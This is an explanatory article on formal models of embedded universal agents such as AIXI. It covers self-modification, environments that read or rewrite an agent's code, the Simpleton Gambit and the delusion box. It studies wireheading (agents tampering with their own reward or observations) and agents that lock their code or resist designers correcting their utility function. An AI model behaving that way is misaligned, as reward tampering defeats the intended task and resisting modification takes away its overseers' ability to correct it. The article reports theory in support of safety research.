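# Agents whose code the world can change or destroy: universal agents, imposed modification and mortality

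## Universal agents and the ways a world can change them

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by a prior, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The best-known one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal standard for artificial general intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires unlimited computation. Theorists study it to learn what a perfectly capable agent would do with a given objective, setting aside the limits of any particular program.

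*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original AIXI agent as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it stands outside its environment. AIXI has a fixed policy (the rule that turns what it has seen into what it does next), and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites that policy. The paper compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Real machines lack this protection, since hardware fails, intruders alter programs, and operators install patches or shut machines down.

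In 2011 Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, began a series of papers that gave the environment access to the agent's code, and later to its memory and computation as well. Such an agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of its own environment. Its designers must ask which objectives would lead it to resist a change to its code, which would lead it to welcome the change, and which would leave it indifferent. This question does not arise for AIXI. An indifferent agent values the future equally with and without the change, so it makes no effort to prevent or cause the change.

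### The loop and the value of an action

At each step, the environment produces an observation and the agent responds with an action. The record of both so far is the history, written h. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau treat each possible environment as a computer program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with h if, given the actions in h, it outputs exactly the observations in h. The agent learns from each new observation by ruling out the programs that would have output something else.

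Before any of this starts, the agent gives each program a prior weight ρ(q). The weight of a history, ρ(h), is the sum of the weights of all the programs still consistent with it. AIXI uses the weight 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the length of the program in bits, so a 10-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Simple worlds are likelier, in other words, but no computable world has weight zero. (The probabilities that such a prior gives to the next observation may sum to less than 1, which makes it a "semimeasure".)

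Two further functions complete the agent. The utility function u scores a history with a number, normally between 0 and 1. The horizon function w(t, k) says how much the utility at a future step k counts for an agent deciding at step t. From these Ring and Orseau build a value for every action by recursion. The value of taking action a after history h is

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over every possible observation o,

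and the value of a history that ends in an observation is

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max v(ha), with the maximum taken over every available action a.

The first line averages over the world's possible responses. The second adds the agent's current utility, weighted by the horizon function, to the value of the best next action, which is calculated with the first line again, one step later. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value. Suppose one button gives utility 0.5 immediately and leads to a situation whose best continuation is worth 0.2, while another gives nothing immediately and leads to a continuation worth 0.9. The agent presses the second button because its total value is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the first.

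The "max" in the second line stands for the agent's own next choice, and the recursion assumes that this choice will be the best one by the same utility function. This assumption is safe for an agent outside its world, since the same code will make the next decision. Once the world can change the code, different code may choose at the next step, and the value of the future depends on what that code does.

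### Four objectives

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that share this machinery and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Every step, each with half the weight of the one before |
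| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation; otherwise 0 | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more environments | Only the step exactly m steps ahead |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the prior described above. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize ρ(h), the total weight of the environments not yet ruled out. This means discarding as many wrong hypotheses as possible, so the agent looks for observations that it cannot predict. In this respect it is close to the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent, which does best in a predictable world. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is never positive, which breaks the rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every utility would fix this without changing any of the agent's choices, as long as the interaction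 never stops.

Each of the four agents also has a non-learning counterpart, which knows the true environment from the start. Ring and Orseau define it by replacing the prior with the true environment in the averaging step. Strictly, several of their arguments apply only to this informed version. They expect, rather than prove, that the learning agent will approach the same behaviour as its experience grows. Much of the paper consists of what they call "statements" and "arguments", with proofs only where they could supply them.

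None of these utility functions refers to the agent's code, so an agent with one of them cares about being overwritten only to the extent that it changes the rewards, goals, predictions or discoveries that follow. A designer therefore cannot tell from the table alone which agents will protect themselves, because that also depends on what the world can do to the agent and how much utility the agent can get afterwards.

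### Degrees of access

In the standard setting, the world has no access to the agent's code. It only receives actions and returns observations, so two agents that always act alike get the same treatment, however different their programs are.

Read access removes that last guarantee. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code, which only the agent could change. The environment can then respond to the agent's code as well as its actions. In a follow-up, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that particular program a reward of 0 and gives any other program a reward of 1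 at every step.

With write access, the world can also change the agent's code, so the "max" in the recursion can no longer assume that the agent will take the best action at each later step. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent outputs an ordinary action together with a description of the code it proposes to run next. The environment then returns the code that will actually run, which may be the proposal, a damaged copy or something unrelated. Ring and Orseau therefore replace the best next action in the recursion with whatever action the returned code selects. An outside device of unlimited speed still executes the code, so the world cannot slow the agent down. The same paper also gives agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations before it receives them.

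AIXI also relies on a perfect record of its past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring drop only this assumption, letting the environment alter the agent's memory but not its code. The agent still reasons flawlessly, but the history h it reasons from may be false.

Their space-time paper combines these kinds of access in the space-embedded agent, which keeps both its code and its memory in the environment. The environment can rewrite either, but an outside oracle still computes the agent's actions. The paper also describes a space-time-embedded agent, which has no oracle, so the environment computes its actions. This removes AIXI's last advantage, unlimited computing power from outside the environment. The agent can have only as much time and memory as the environment supplies. Orseau and Ring note that under these limits AIXI would compute forever without ever taking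 an action.

They also claim that embedding has an advantage, because a space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, such as engineers updating it to use new sensors. They say AIXI cannot do this even in principle.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the space-time model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Hibbard (2015) objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the model relies on a probability distribution over the future given the past, but Orseau and Ring do not say how to assign the probabilities. Most of the usable results therefore come from the intermediate levels, where the world can do one or two things to the agent and the rest of the AIXI framework stays the same.

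### Changes the agent chooses and changes the world imposes

Under write access, the agent proposes its next code at each step, and the environment returns the code that runs. The agent has chosen a modification if it proposes new code and the environment returns that code unchanged, and the modification is imposed if the environment returns anything other than the proposal.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a borderline case. It is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will improve its expected utility. Orseau and Ring observe that outsiders could submit new code to such a machine together with a proof, and that it could adopt the code after checking the proof. They call this a restricted form of external modification. The restriction is severe because the machine adopts only code that passes its own test, whereas an attacker with write access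 could change the code without passing any test.

Most of the early theory dealt with chosen changes, and its main finding was reassuring. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proved a version of it in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), and it appears in his later book as Proposition 8.1. He considers an agent whose every decision has two parts, an action and the policy that will make the next decision. The optimal agent picks the pair with the highest value. Hibbard's proposition is that this agent will never choose to replace its policy, and it rests on three premises:

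- The environment has no access to the agent except through observations and actions.
- The agent has enough resources to compute the values involved.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, never to break a tie.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the optimal policy switches to a different one. By the tie rule, the new policy must have a strictly higher value. Since that value is an average over possible observations, the new policy must still be strictly better after at least one of them. Both policies have earned the same utility up to that point, so the difference must lie in what they choose next. But the optimal policy, by definition, chooses the best available pair of action and successor at every history, so no other policy can have a higher value there, which contradicts the supposition.

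The agent will therefore not choose to change its utility function or the rate at which it discounts the future. An agent cannot use its old model of the world to judge whether a new one will predict better, so Hibbard makes learning a better model from past observations part of the agent's definition instead of something it chooses to do to increase utility.

For embedded agents, the premise about access matters most. In Hibbard's equations, an exchange with the environment leaves the agent's policy unchanged, so the same code that chose the action evaluates the resulting observation. If some observations could overwrite the code, the average over observations would include futures in which another program is running, and the proof would no longer hold as written. Even if the proof were repaired, an agent that never proposes to change its own code might still do nothing to stop others from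 changing it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences of a modification and evaluates the future by the agent's current utility function. They proved that under those conditions, even without Hibbard's rule about ties, every optimal policy makes only harmless changes along the course of events it actually follows. Hibbard had shown only that a non-modifying optimal policy exists.

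They too leave imposed changes aside, and refer readers to Orseau and Ring for a model in which the environment can change the agent. But their notion of self-modification is broad enough to include a Mars rover damaging its own computer by driving into a rock, because the damage follows from the rover's action and the model assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do to it. The model would not cover a rock rolling down a hill onto a parked rover.

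If an agent keeps its code because a successor with the same utility function will serve that function best, it plausibly has the same reason to keep others from rewriting the code, but this is a rule of thumb and does not hold in general. Everitt and colleagues remark, without a theorem, that the agents they prove safe will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. Hibbard likewise expects agents that take their vulnerability into account to protect themselves, because a damaged agent is less able to maximise its utility. A small example shows where the rule can fail.

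### The lock example

In one example, an agent is due to receive a reward at each of ten steps. Just before each reward, something in the world may permanently overwrite the agent's code. The probability of this is 0.1 per step if the agent leaves itself unlocked and 0.01 if it locks itself at the start.

Unlocked, the agent is still intact at the first reward with probability 0.9, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and at the k-th with probability 0.9^k. Adding these up over the ten steps gives the expected number of steps on which the original code is running:

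- unlocked: 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ = 5.86
- locked: 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰ = 9.47

The chance of lasting all ten steps is about 35% without the lock and 90% with it. (If the danger came just after each reward instead of just before, the two sums would be 6.51 and 9.56.)

The lock therefore gives the agent about 3.6 extra intact steps. Let r be the average utility of a step on which the original code runs, and s the average utility of a step on which the replacement runs, both measured by the agent's present utility function. Locking then changes expected total utility by 3.6 × (r − s). If r is larger than s, the agent gains by locking and would give up anything worth less than that gain to do so. If r and s are equal, it is indifferent. If s is larger, it does better unlocked and may even seek out whatever overwrites its code.

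The lock's effect also depends on the horizon function. If all ten steps count equally, the lock shifts 36% of the total weight from replaced code to intact code. Under the goal-seeking agent's horizon, where each step has half the weight of the one before, it shifts only 16%, because most of the weight falls on early steps, when the agent's code would probably still be intact without the lock.

All of this assumes that the agent's calculation includes the overwriting. Everitt and colleagues call a value function "ignorant" if it predicts the future as though the present policy will go on choosing, whatever happens to the code. They note that agents built on a dualist picture of the world typically have such value functions. An ignorant agent in this example expects ten intact steps with or without the lock, so it sees no benefit in locking, even if it would lose every later reward by being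 overwritten.

For an agent that does take the overwriting into account, s remains to be determined. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward from the environment, so s is whatever reward the environment gives while the replacement is running, and nothing in the agent's definition requires s to be less than r.

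## A world that reads the code and pays the agent to disable itself

An environment that can read but not change the agent's code cannot delete the agent. It can still give the agent a reason to delete itself, by rewarding some programs and not others. In this setting, from *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* by Orseau and Ring, the program the agent proposes is always the one that runs next. The agent therefore chooses every modification, though it may do so only because the environment rewards it. Orseau and Ring won a prize at the 2011 AGI conference for the strongest contribution to the theory of artificial general intelligence, for this paper and its companion on write access, according to AGI-11's *Prizes* page.

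### The Simpleton Gambit

In the first paper of the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), Orseau and Ring ask whether an ideal agent would modify itself to its own detriment. They introduce the problem with an offer to a human being, which they call the Simpleton Gambit. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will instantly and permanently make you happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose. In return, you become as intelligent as a stone. There is also a small chance that the operation will go wrong.

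For an artificial agent, the promised happiness becomes high utility, and the stone becomes a simpleton, a program that always outputs the same action. The exchange can then run as follows:

1. The agent comes to give some probability to an environment that provides very high utility to simpletons.
2. It outputs an ordinary action together with the code of a simpleton.
3. The environment reads the new code and checks that it really is a simpleton.
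4. The simpleton runs from the next step on. It outputs its one action and proposes itself again as the next code, so it never turns back into anything else.
5. If the offer was genuine, the environment delivers the promised observations at every later step.

The environment can do the check in step 3 by requiring one particular simpleton and comparing the agent's code with that simpleton's code. It can't use a general test for simpletons, because no program can work out, for every possible piece of code, whether that code will always output the same action.

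Hibbard's proof that an optimal agent never chooses to replace its policy does not rule out the gambit. In his proof, two policies that have earned the same utility so far can differ in value only through their later actions. An environment that can read the agent's code can also reward one program more than another for the same actions, so a simpleton may earn more utility even if it chooses worse at every step.

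### When the offer is worth taking

Suppose the agent has ten steps left, all counting equally, and earns an average of 0.6 a step with its own code. A genuine offer pays a simpleton 1 at every step. If the offer is a sham, the simpleton repeats its one action in an ordinary world and earns 0.1 a step. Refusing is worth 6. Accepting is worth 10 if the offer is genuine and 1 if it is not, so an agent that gives probability p to a genuine offer values acceptance at

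10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

This equals 6 when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. The agent accepts if p is higher, refuses if p is lower, and is indifferent if p is exactly 5/9. In general, the threshold is (r − s)/(g − s), where g is the average utility of a simpleton under a genuine offer, s is its average under a sham, and r is the agent's own average.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry covers the two extremes. A utility maximiser accepts a real offer because nothing else yields as much, and an agent that wrongly believes in the offer ends up with a very low payoff. If accepting yields 10 when the offer is genuine and 1 when it is a sham, an agent that is 90% sure of the offer expects 9.1 from accepting, against 6 from refusing, so it is right to accept given what it believes. It loses 5 relative to refusing if the offer is a sham. An agent that refuses a genuine offer loses 4, but it can reconsider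 at the next step, which an agent that has become a simpleton cannot do.

The threshold rises steeply with the reward the agent already earns. An agent that earns 0.95 a step needs to be 94% sure that the offer will be honoured, while one that earns 0.2 needs to be only 11% sure. An environment that controls ordinary rewards can therefore make the offer more attractive without improving it, by giving intelligent programs less reward. If it cuts their reward to 0.1, which is what a cheated simpleton gets, the agent has nothing to lose and accepts at any probability above zero. The environment cannot overcome the agent's doubts by promising an astronomically large reward, because utilities cannot exceed 1.

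A delay also makes the agent less willing to accept. Suppose the operation takes two steps, during which the agent earns nothing. With ten equally weighted steps, a genuine offer is then worth 8 and a sham 0.8, and the threshold rises to 0.72. If the horizon function instead halves the weight at each step, the first two steps carry about three quarters of the total weight, and the agent refuses even an offer it knows is genuine.

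The offer is much more dangerous when the environment can read the agent's code than when it merely pays for foolish behaviour. If the environment saw only actions, the agent could keep its code, output the simpleton's action for one step and see whether the reward arrived. It would continue and collect 10 if the offer were genuine, or earn 0.1 once, return to its normal behaviour and finish with 5.5 if it were a sham. Imitation would be worth trying if the probability of a genuine offer were above 0.11, compared with 0.56 for actually becoming a simpleton. An environment that reads the code can prevent this, because it can see that a program which keeps the option to stop imitating a simpleton is not one.

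An environment can also catch an imitator by simulating it, without reading its code. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do in hypothetical situations. Such an environment could simulate the imitator in a case where the rewards stop, and detect that it goes back to acting intelligently. The paper starts from the premise that, to perform well, an agent usually has to attend to whatever the environment's outputs depend on, which here includes its own behaviour in situations that never arise.

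### How the four agents respond

The four agents have different utility functions, so the environment has to offer each of them something different. The simplest case is agents that know the environment and therefore know whether the offer is genuine. Their utility and horizon functions determine whether they accept it.

The reinforcement-learning agent compares the rewards it would get as a simpleton over the next m steps with the most it could get by its own efforts. If the simpleton's total is higher, the agent accepts the offer. The simpleton has no utility function with which to value the rewards, but this doesn't affect the decision because the agent scores future histories with its current utility function.

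The goal-seeking agent accepts the offer if becoming a simpleton gets it to the goal sooner. Under its horizon function, a goal reached five steps from now is worth 1/32 and one reached three steps from now is worth 1/8. If the agent can reach the goal alone in five steps and the environment will give it to a simpleton in three, the agent accepts. It would refuse if the environment took six. Nothing after the goal has any value, so once the goal is secure, the permanent loss of its intelligence does not matter to the agent.

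The prediction-seeking agent is harder to tempt. If it knows the environment's program and uses it to make predictions, it can calculate every observation in advance and already earns 1, the maximum, at every step. The environment can at best match this, perhaps by always sending simpletons the same observation, which would leave the agent indifferent to the offer.

The knowledge-seeking agent can be tempted even when it is informed, because its utility still depends on how many environments the history would rule out under the original prior. Suppose the environments consistent with its history have a total weight of 0.01, and its best experiments would reduce this to 0.004 within m steps. The environment could offer simpletons a stream of observations that reduces it to 0.001. The agent accepts, although the program that receives the observations will understand none of them, because its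 utility depends on what the history contains, whether or not anyone can use it.

Learning agents face the additional problem that they cannot test the offer, because accepting it turns them into simpletons, which cannot learn. Before accepting, an agent may still be considering two programs that agree on everything it has seen and differ only in what they do to simpletons. The programs will keep agreeing as long as the agent refuses, so further refusals do not change their relative weights. The gambit is therefore an awkward case for the expectation that a learner will come to behave like its informed counterpart.

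The decision then depends on the prior. With AIXI's prior, each additional bit in a program halves its weight. If the genuine and sham programs are equally long, the agent gives the offer a probability of 1/2 of being genuine, which is below the threshold of 0.56, and refuses. If the genuine program is one bit shorter, the probability is 2/3, and the agent accepts. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the theory doesn't single out one language as correct. Two equally ideal reinforcement-learning agents with the same experience could therefore make opposite decisions about destroying themselves.

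Indirect evidence can support a high probability that the offer is genuine. If the environment has kept many small promises, a program that keeps those and breaks only the large one usually has to specify the exception, which makes it longer and therefore less likely. The patient who trusts the scientist is in roughly this position. The agent still can't rule out a sham, because nothing it has seen contradicts one.

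Among learners, the prediction-seeking agent can gain from becoming a simpleton, at least early on, because an environment could confuse intelligent programs and be perfectly regular for simpletons. But the environment can cause only a limited number of errors. Whenever the agent predicts the likeliest observation and is wrong, the observation that occurred had at most half of the remaining weight, so the error at least halves the weight of the surviving programs. That weight can never fall below the weight of the true program, which always survives. A 20-bit environment can therefore cause at most 20 errors, however hostile it is. Once the agent has made them, becoming a simpleton cannot improve its predictions.

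A knowledge-seeking learner has a motive that the other three lack for accepting an offer it cannot assess, because accepting is an experiment. If the genuine and sham programs each hold half of the remaining weight, accepting immediately eliminates one half. But the agent could then learn only what the environment happened to reveal. If it has ten independent experiments available, each of which would also halve the weight, it does better to keep investigating, which would leave about a thousandth of the present weight. It accepts only if it expects simpletons to receive more information than it could find by choosing its own actions.

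### Mortality as the end of optimisation

An agent that accepts the gambit becomes a program that no longer optimises its utility. Mortality first enters the theory in this form, and Orseau and Ring describe an agent's modifications as "possibly leading to its own demise".

After this kind of death, the simpleton still outputs actions, the environment still returns observations, and the history grows longer. The original utility function can still score that history, even though no program uses it to make decisions. Death therefore has an ordinary value for the living agent, which is s from the lock example, the average utility of a step on which the replacement runs. If the offer is genuine, the environment has raised s to 1, above anything the agent can get alive, so the agent has no reason to avoid losing its code.

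If the world can read the agent's code but not change it, the agent can die only by its own act. An agent that never proposes new code is safe from everything the environment can do except give it low rewards. The same restriction makes the loss permanent, because nothing outside the agent can restore a simpleton to its former program.

An agent whose code the environment can read may need to make harmless changes to that code. Suppose the environment singles out the agent's program for zero reward. If the agent's code is fixed, it can't avoid this, but an agent that can rewrite itself can alter an irrelevant line, make the same choices as before, and collect the full reward. A blanket rule against self-modification would prevent the agent's suicide, but it would also prevent this escape.

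### Judging the future by present standards

An agent can judge the future by its current utility function, as Everitt and colleagues require for harmless self-modification, and still accept the environment's reward for disabling itself. The requirement does block another route to the same result. An agent that judged each future by whatever utility function it would have at the time could install one that gives every history the maximum score. It would then rate its future as perfect without any reward from the environment.

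The LessWrong discussion *universal agents and utility functions* raises this kind of worry about agents that "choose big, easy utility functions". One participant expects a proposed design, Agent 2, to accept the gambit, but thinks the likelihood depends heavily on the number of steps remaining, the advantage gained, and how strongly the present utility function counts against the change.

An agent that judges modifications by its present utility function can still accept one that disables it, if the environment can satisfy that function. A reinforcement-learning agent's present utility is its reward, which a genuine offer supplies. The agent predicts that it will become a simpleton, but it scores the resulting history by its current utility function and finds it the best available. By that standard the modification is harmless. Whether its designers would agree depends on whether they wanted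 the rewards themselves or the intelligent work that the rewards were meant to encourage.

The agent would refuse only if its utility function valued something the environment cannot give a simpleton. For example, if the function measured the number of diseases cured by the agent's own research, pleasant observations would not persuade it to accept. But if the agent cared only about how many diseases were cured, no matter by whom, the environment could still tempt it by offering to cure them all.

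### Small errors and distant steps

In the numerical example the agent gives up its intelligence at once, so the environment must offer a large reward. An environment that reads code can also reward a program that works normally for a while and then turns into a simpleton. The program must contain a clause that sets the date of the change and prevents its own deletion.

A reinforcement-learning agent that counts the next m steps equally and nothing beyond them will accept such a clause for any increase in reward, however small, if the clause takes effect after those m steps. One step later, the agent's m-step window has moved forward and it would object, but it is already bound by the clause.

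A small reward can also persuade an agent to disable itself if its concern for the future fades gradually. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before and the weights add up to 1, the first step has weight 0.1, and all the steps from the 45th onwards have a combined weight of 0.9⁴⁴, slightly under 0.01. If the agent gets a reward of 0.6 a step and a simpleton gets 0.1, becoming a simpleton at the 45th step lowers the agent's total weighted reward by about 0.005. Raising its reward by 0.05 on the first step makes up for that. The agent comes out slightly ahead by its own utility and horizon functions, so accepting is not a mistake.

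If the agent is allowed a small error, the environment may not have to offer any reward to get the agent to disable itself. Suppose the agent's choices can fall short of the best available value by up to 0.01. If the same program makes every decision, this does little harm, because at every step the program gets within 0.01 of the best it could do from there. But if the agent can choose its successor, it can pick a program that performs perfectly for 44 steps and then becomes a simpleton forever. That choice is within the permitted error because everything from the 45th step on is worth less than 0.01 to the agent when it chooses.

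The same decline can come about gradually. The next step counts for only 0.9 as much as the present one, so a successor that falls short by 0.01/0.9, or 0.0111, looks to the present program like a shortfall of 0.01. That successor can accept one that falls short by 0.0123, and so on. After n replacements the permitted shortfall is 0.01/0.9ⁿ:

| Replacements | Permitted shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
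| 10 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.082 |
| 30 | 0.236 |
| 40 | 0.677 |
| 44 | more than 1, the whole of the attainable value |

The shortfall grows exponentially, doubling about every six and a half steps. It grows more slowly if the agent is more patient. If each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, the shortfall takes 459 replacements to reach the whole attainable value instead of 44.

These worst-case figures show how bad a successor can be before the agent's standard of choice excludes it. An agent whose errors were random might never come close to them, but an environment that offers rewards can push the errors in one direction by giving a trivial bonus for each small step towards a simpleton. The first program never loses more than 0.01 by its own discounted measure, because it discounts later losses as fast as they grow. The harm falls on anyone who cares about the hundredth step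 as much as the first, which presumably includes the people who built the agent.

Other imperfections do not build up in this way. Suppose an agent always finds the best option according to its utility function, but that function differs from the intended one by at most 0.01 on any history. The agent overrates its chosen policy by at most 0.01 and underrates the truly best policy by at most 0.01, so it loses at most 0.02 overall, however many successors it could choose from. By its own utility function, the agent gains nothing from replacing that function unless the environment rewards the replacement, so without such a reward the error stays the same size.

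The loss from a slightly wrong model of the environment is limited in a similar way. Suppose the model's probability for any set of possible observations is off by at most 0.001 at every step. The difference between the predicted and actual futures then grows by at most that much per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average step, weighted by how much it counts, lies nine steps ahead. The estimated value of any policy is therefore off by at most 0.009, and the agent loses at most 0.018 by choosing the wrong one.

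An agent that believes a sham offer has a much larger error than this. It may be right about every observation it has received and still assign a probability of 0.9 to a payment that will never come.

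## A world that can rewrite the agent's code

The Simpleton Gambit works only because the environment controls the agent's rewards. A capable agent would probably gain some control over them too, perhaps by tampering with the sensor that reports them. Ring and Orseau consider that possibility before they let the world change the agent's code. An agent that can set its own reward no longer has to earn it, but it can do this only while its code keeps running, so it has a new reason to protect that code.

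### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the agent's task, and a delusion box between it and the agent. At each step the agent outputs an action and a program. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the result. The program leaves observations unchanged until the agent changes it. The inner environment does not receive the program, so it cannot reward or punish the agent for using the box.

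This behaviour is usually called wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces it to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. He regards the delusion box as a precise analogue for reinforcement-learning agents and a natural extension of the idea to agents without a reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models wireheading without a separate box. The agent sees only an observed reward, and its actions can alter the function that converts the true reward into the observed one.

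Using the box differs from self-modification because it leaves the agent's code and utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and could use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function would not use the bug, because its successor would stop trying to win. But their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

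### Which agents use the box

Statement 1 in the paper is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a working box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, because a working box can deliver the maximum reward every time. Not using it is worth at most

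P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r),

because a world without a box might pay the maximum anyway. The first quantity exceeds the second once

P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work therefore uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that in a world without the box, trying it earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum. If sending a useless program loses no reward, the agent can try one at any probability above zero. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs.

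The thresholds also depend on the cap on rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors, after which every reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same calculation puts the threshold for such a tile at about 10⁻¹⁶, so almost any probability the agent assigns to the tile's existence would exceed it.

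Statement 2 covers the goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends only on whether its observations satisfy the goal. The box can produce those observations directly. If the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal is three observations long, using the box is worth at least P/8, since each step counts half as much as the one before. If the agent would need five steps to reach the goal without the box, doing so is worth at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/4. If it would need ten steps, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. The threshold for P falls as the goal gets harder to reach without the box.

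The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict its own program's output (Statement 3). Suppose the true environment has weight 2⁻²⁰ and all the environments containing a box have a combined weight of 1/8. Each error at least halves the surviving weight, so the agent could make up to 20 errors while learning the true environment, but only about three before it believes there is a box. It then programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and makes no more errors. The paper's informed prediction-seeking agent still has this reason to use the box, because it plans with the true environment but predicts with its prior.

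The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. According to Statement 4, its informed version will not use the box consistently. Every environment with a working box returns the same output for the agent's program, so that output cannot help the agent tell them apart. In the numerical example, the weight of the surviving environments cannot fall below 1/8 while the agent watches its own program. If it observes the inner environment instead, the weight can fall towards 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. The agent might still use the box once, to find out whether the box is there.

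Hibbard adds that the knowledge-seeking agent's preference for the inner environment may depend on the box being unable to generate random observations. Otherwise, the box would give the agent an endless supply of the unpredictable input that its utility function rewards. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes the more general point that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise and neglects finding out which environment it is in. An alternative design seeks the observations that it expects to change its beliefs about the environment most. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, watching it land won't change those beliefs, even though the outcome is unpredictable.

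LessWrong (2013) describes the delusion box as a way for an agent to sabotage its own source of information. That description fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to overwrite their observations to maximize their utility. The reinforcement-learning agent, however, can overwrite its reward alone and leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare it with a human drug user but point out that, unlike the human, it can still reason and receive information. It can therefore still watch for threats, which matters once the world can harm it.

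### The value of a future that other code acts out

With only a delusion box, the agent is immortal and has nothing to lose by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau next add write access, so that each observation includes the code c that will run next, whether or not the agent proposed it. The agent values an action a after history h by the paper's equation 4:

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], summed over every possible observation o.

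Here h′ is the history with the action and observation added, and c(h′) is the next action taken by the returned code. The original recursion used the best available action instead of c(h′). The utility function u and the horizon function w are still those of the original agent, looking ahead from the present step t. If a simpleton takes over and runs for a thousand steps, the original agent's utility function is still used to score all of those steps.

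Suppose an agent has two steps left and all its available actions earn 0.5 on the first step. With probability 0.9 the world then returns the agent's own code, which earns 0.8 on the second step, and with probability 0.1 it returns a simpleton, which earns 0.1. By equation 4 the two steps are worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.23.

The original recursion would give 1.30, because it assumes that something will take the 0.8 action whichever code the world returns. If there is also an action that earns only 0.45 immediately but is certain to keep the code safe, that action is worth 1.25 under either calculation. The agent that uses equation 4 takes the safe action, but the agent that uses the original recursion doesn't.

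Only c(h′) gives the agent a reason to protect its code. The equation has no separate bonus for keeping the original code or penalty for losing it. Everitt and colleagues call value functions of this form "realistic" and list resistance to modification as the main risk of such functions. But the agent resists only if the returned code would do worse by the original utility function. It would lose no utility from a replacement that chose the same actions, unless the world treated the two programs differently.

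### The survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which does value its code for its own sake. Its utility is 1 at each step on which the world returns its original code and 0 otherwise. Like the reinforcement-learning agent, it gives equal weight to each of the next m steps.

The agent fails this test if even one irrelevant line of its code changes, so the survival agent would avoid a harmless edit as firmly as it would avoid becoming a simpleton. It would even refuse an edit that lets it escape an environment hostile to its particular program, unless refusing would leave it with fewer steps in which its code is intact. In a follow-up paper, Orseau and Ring sketch a looser test, in which utility is 1 as long as a critical part of the agent, its "heart", keeps a certain pattern, so the rest of the agent can change freely.

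Knowledge can help a survival agent avoid danger, but according to Statement 5, the agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe a world with two actions. Action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the world delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The agent loses one unit of utility when its program is deleted, so deletion can work like a negative reward. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never takes action 0 again.

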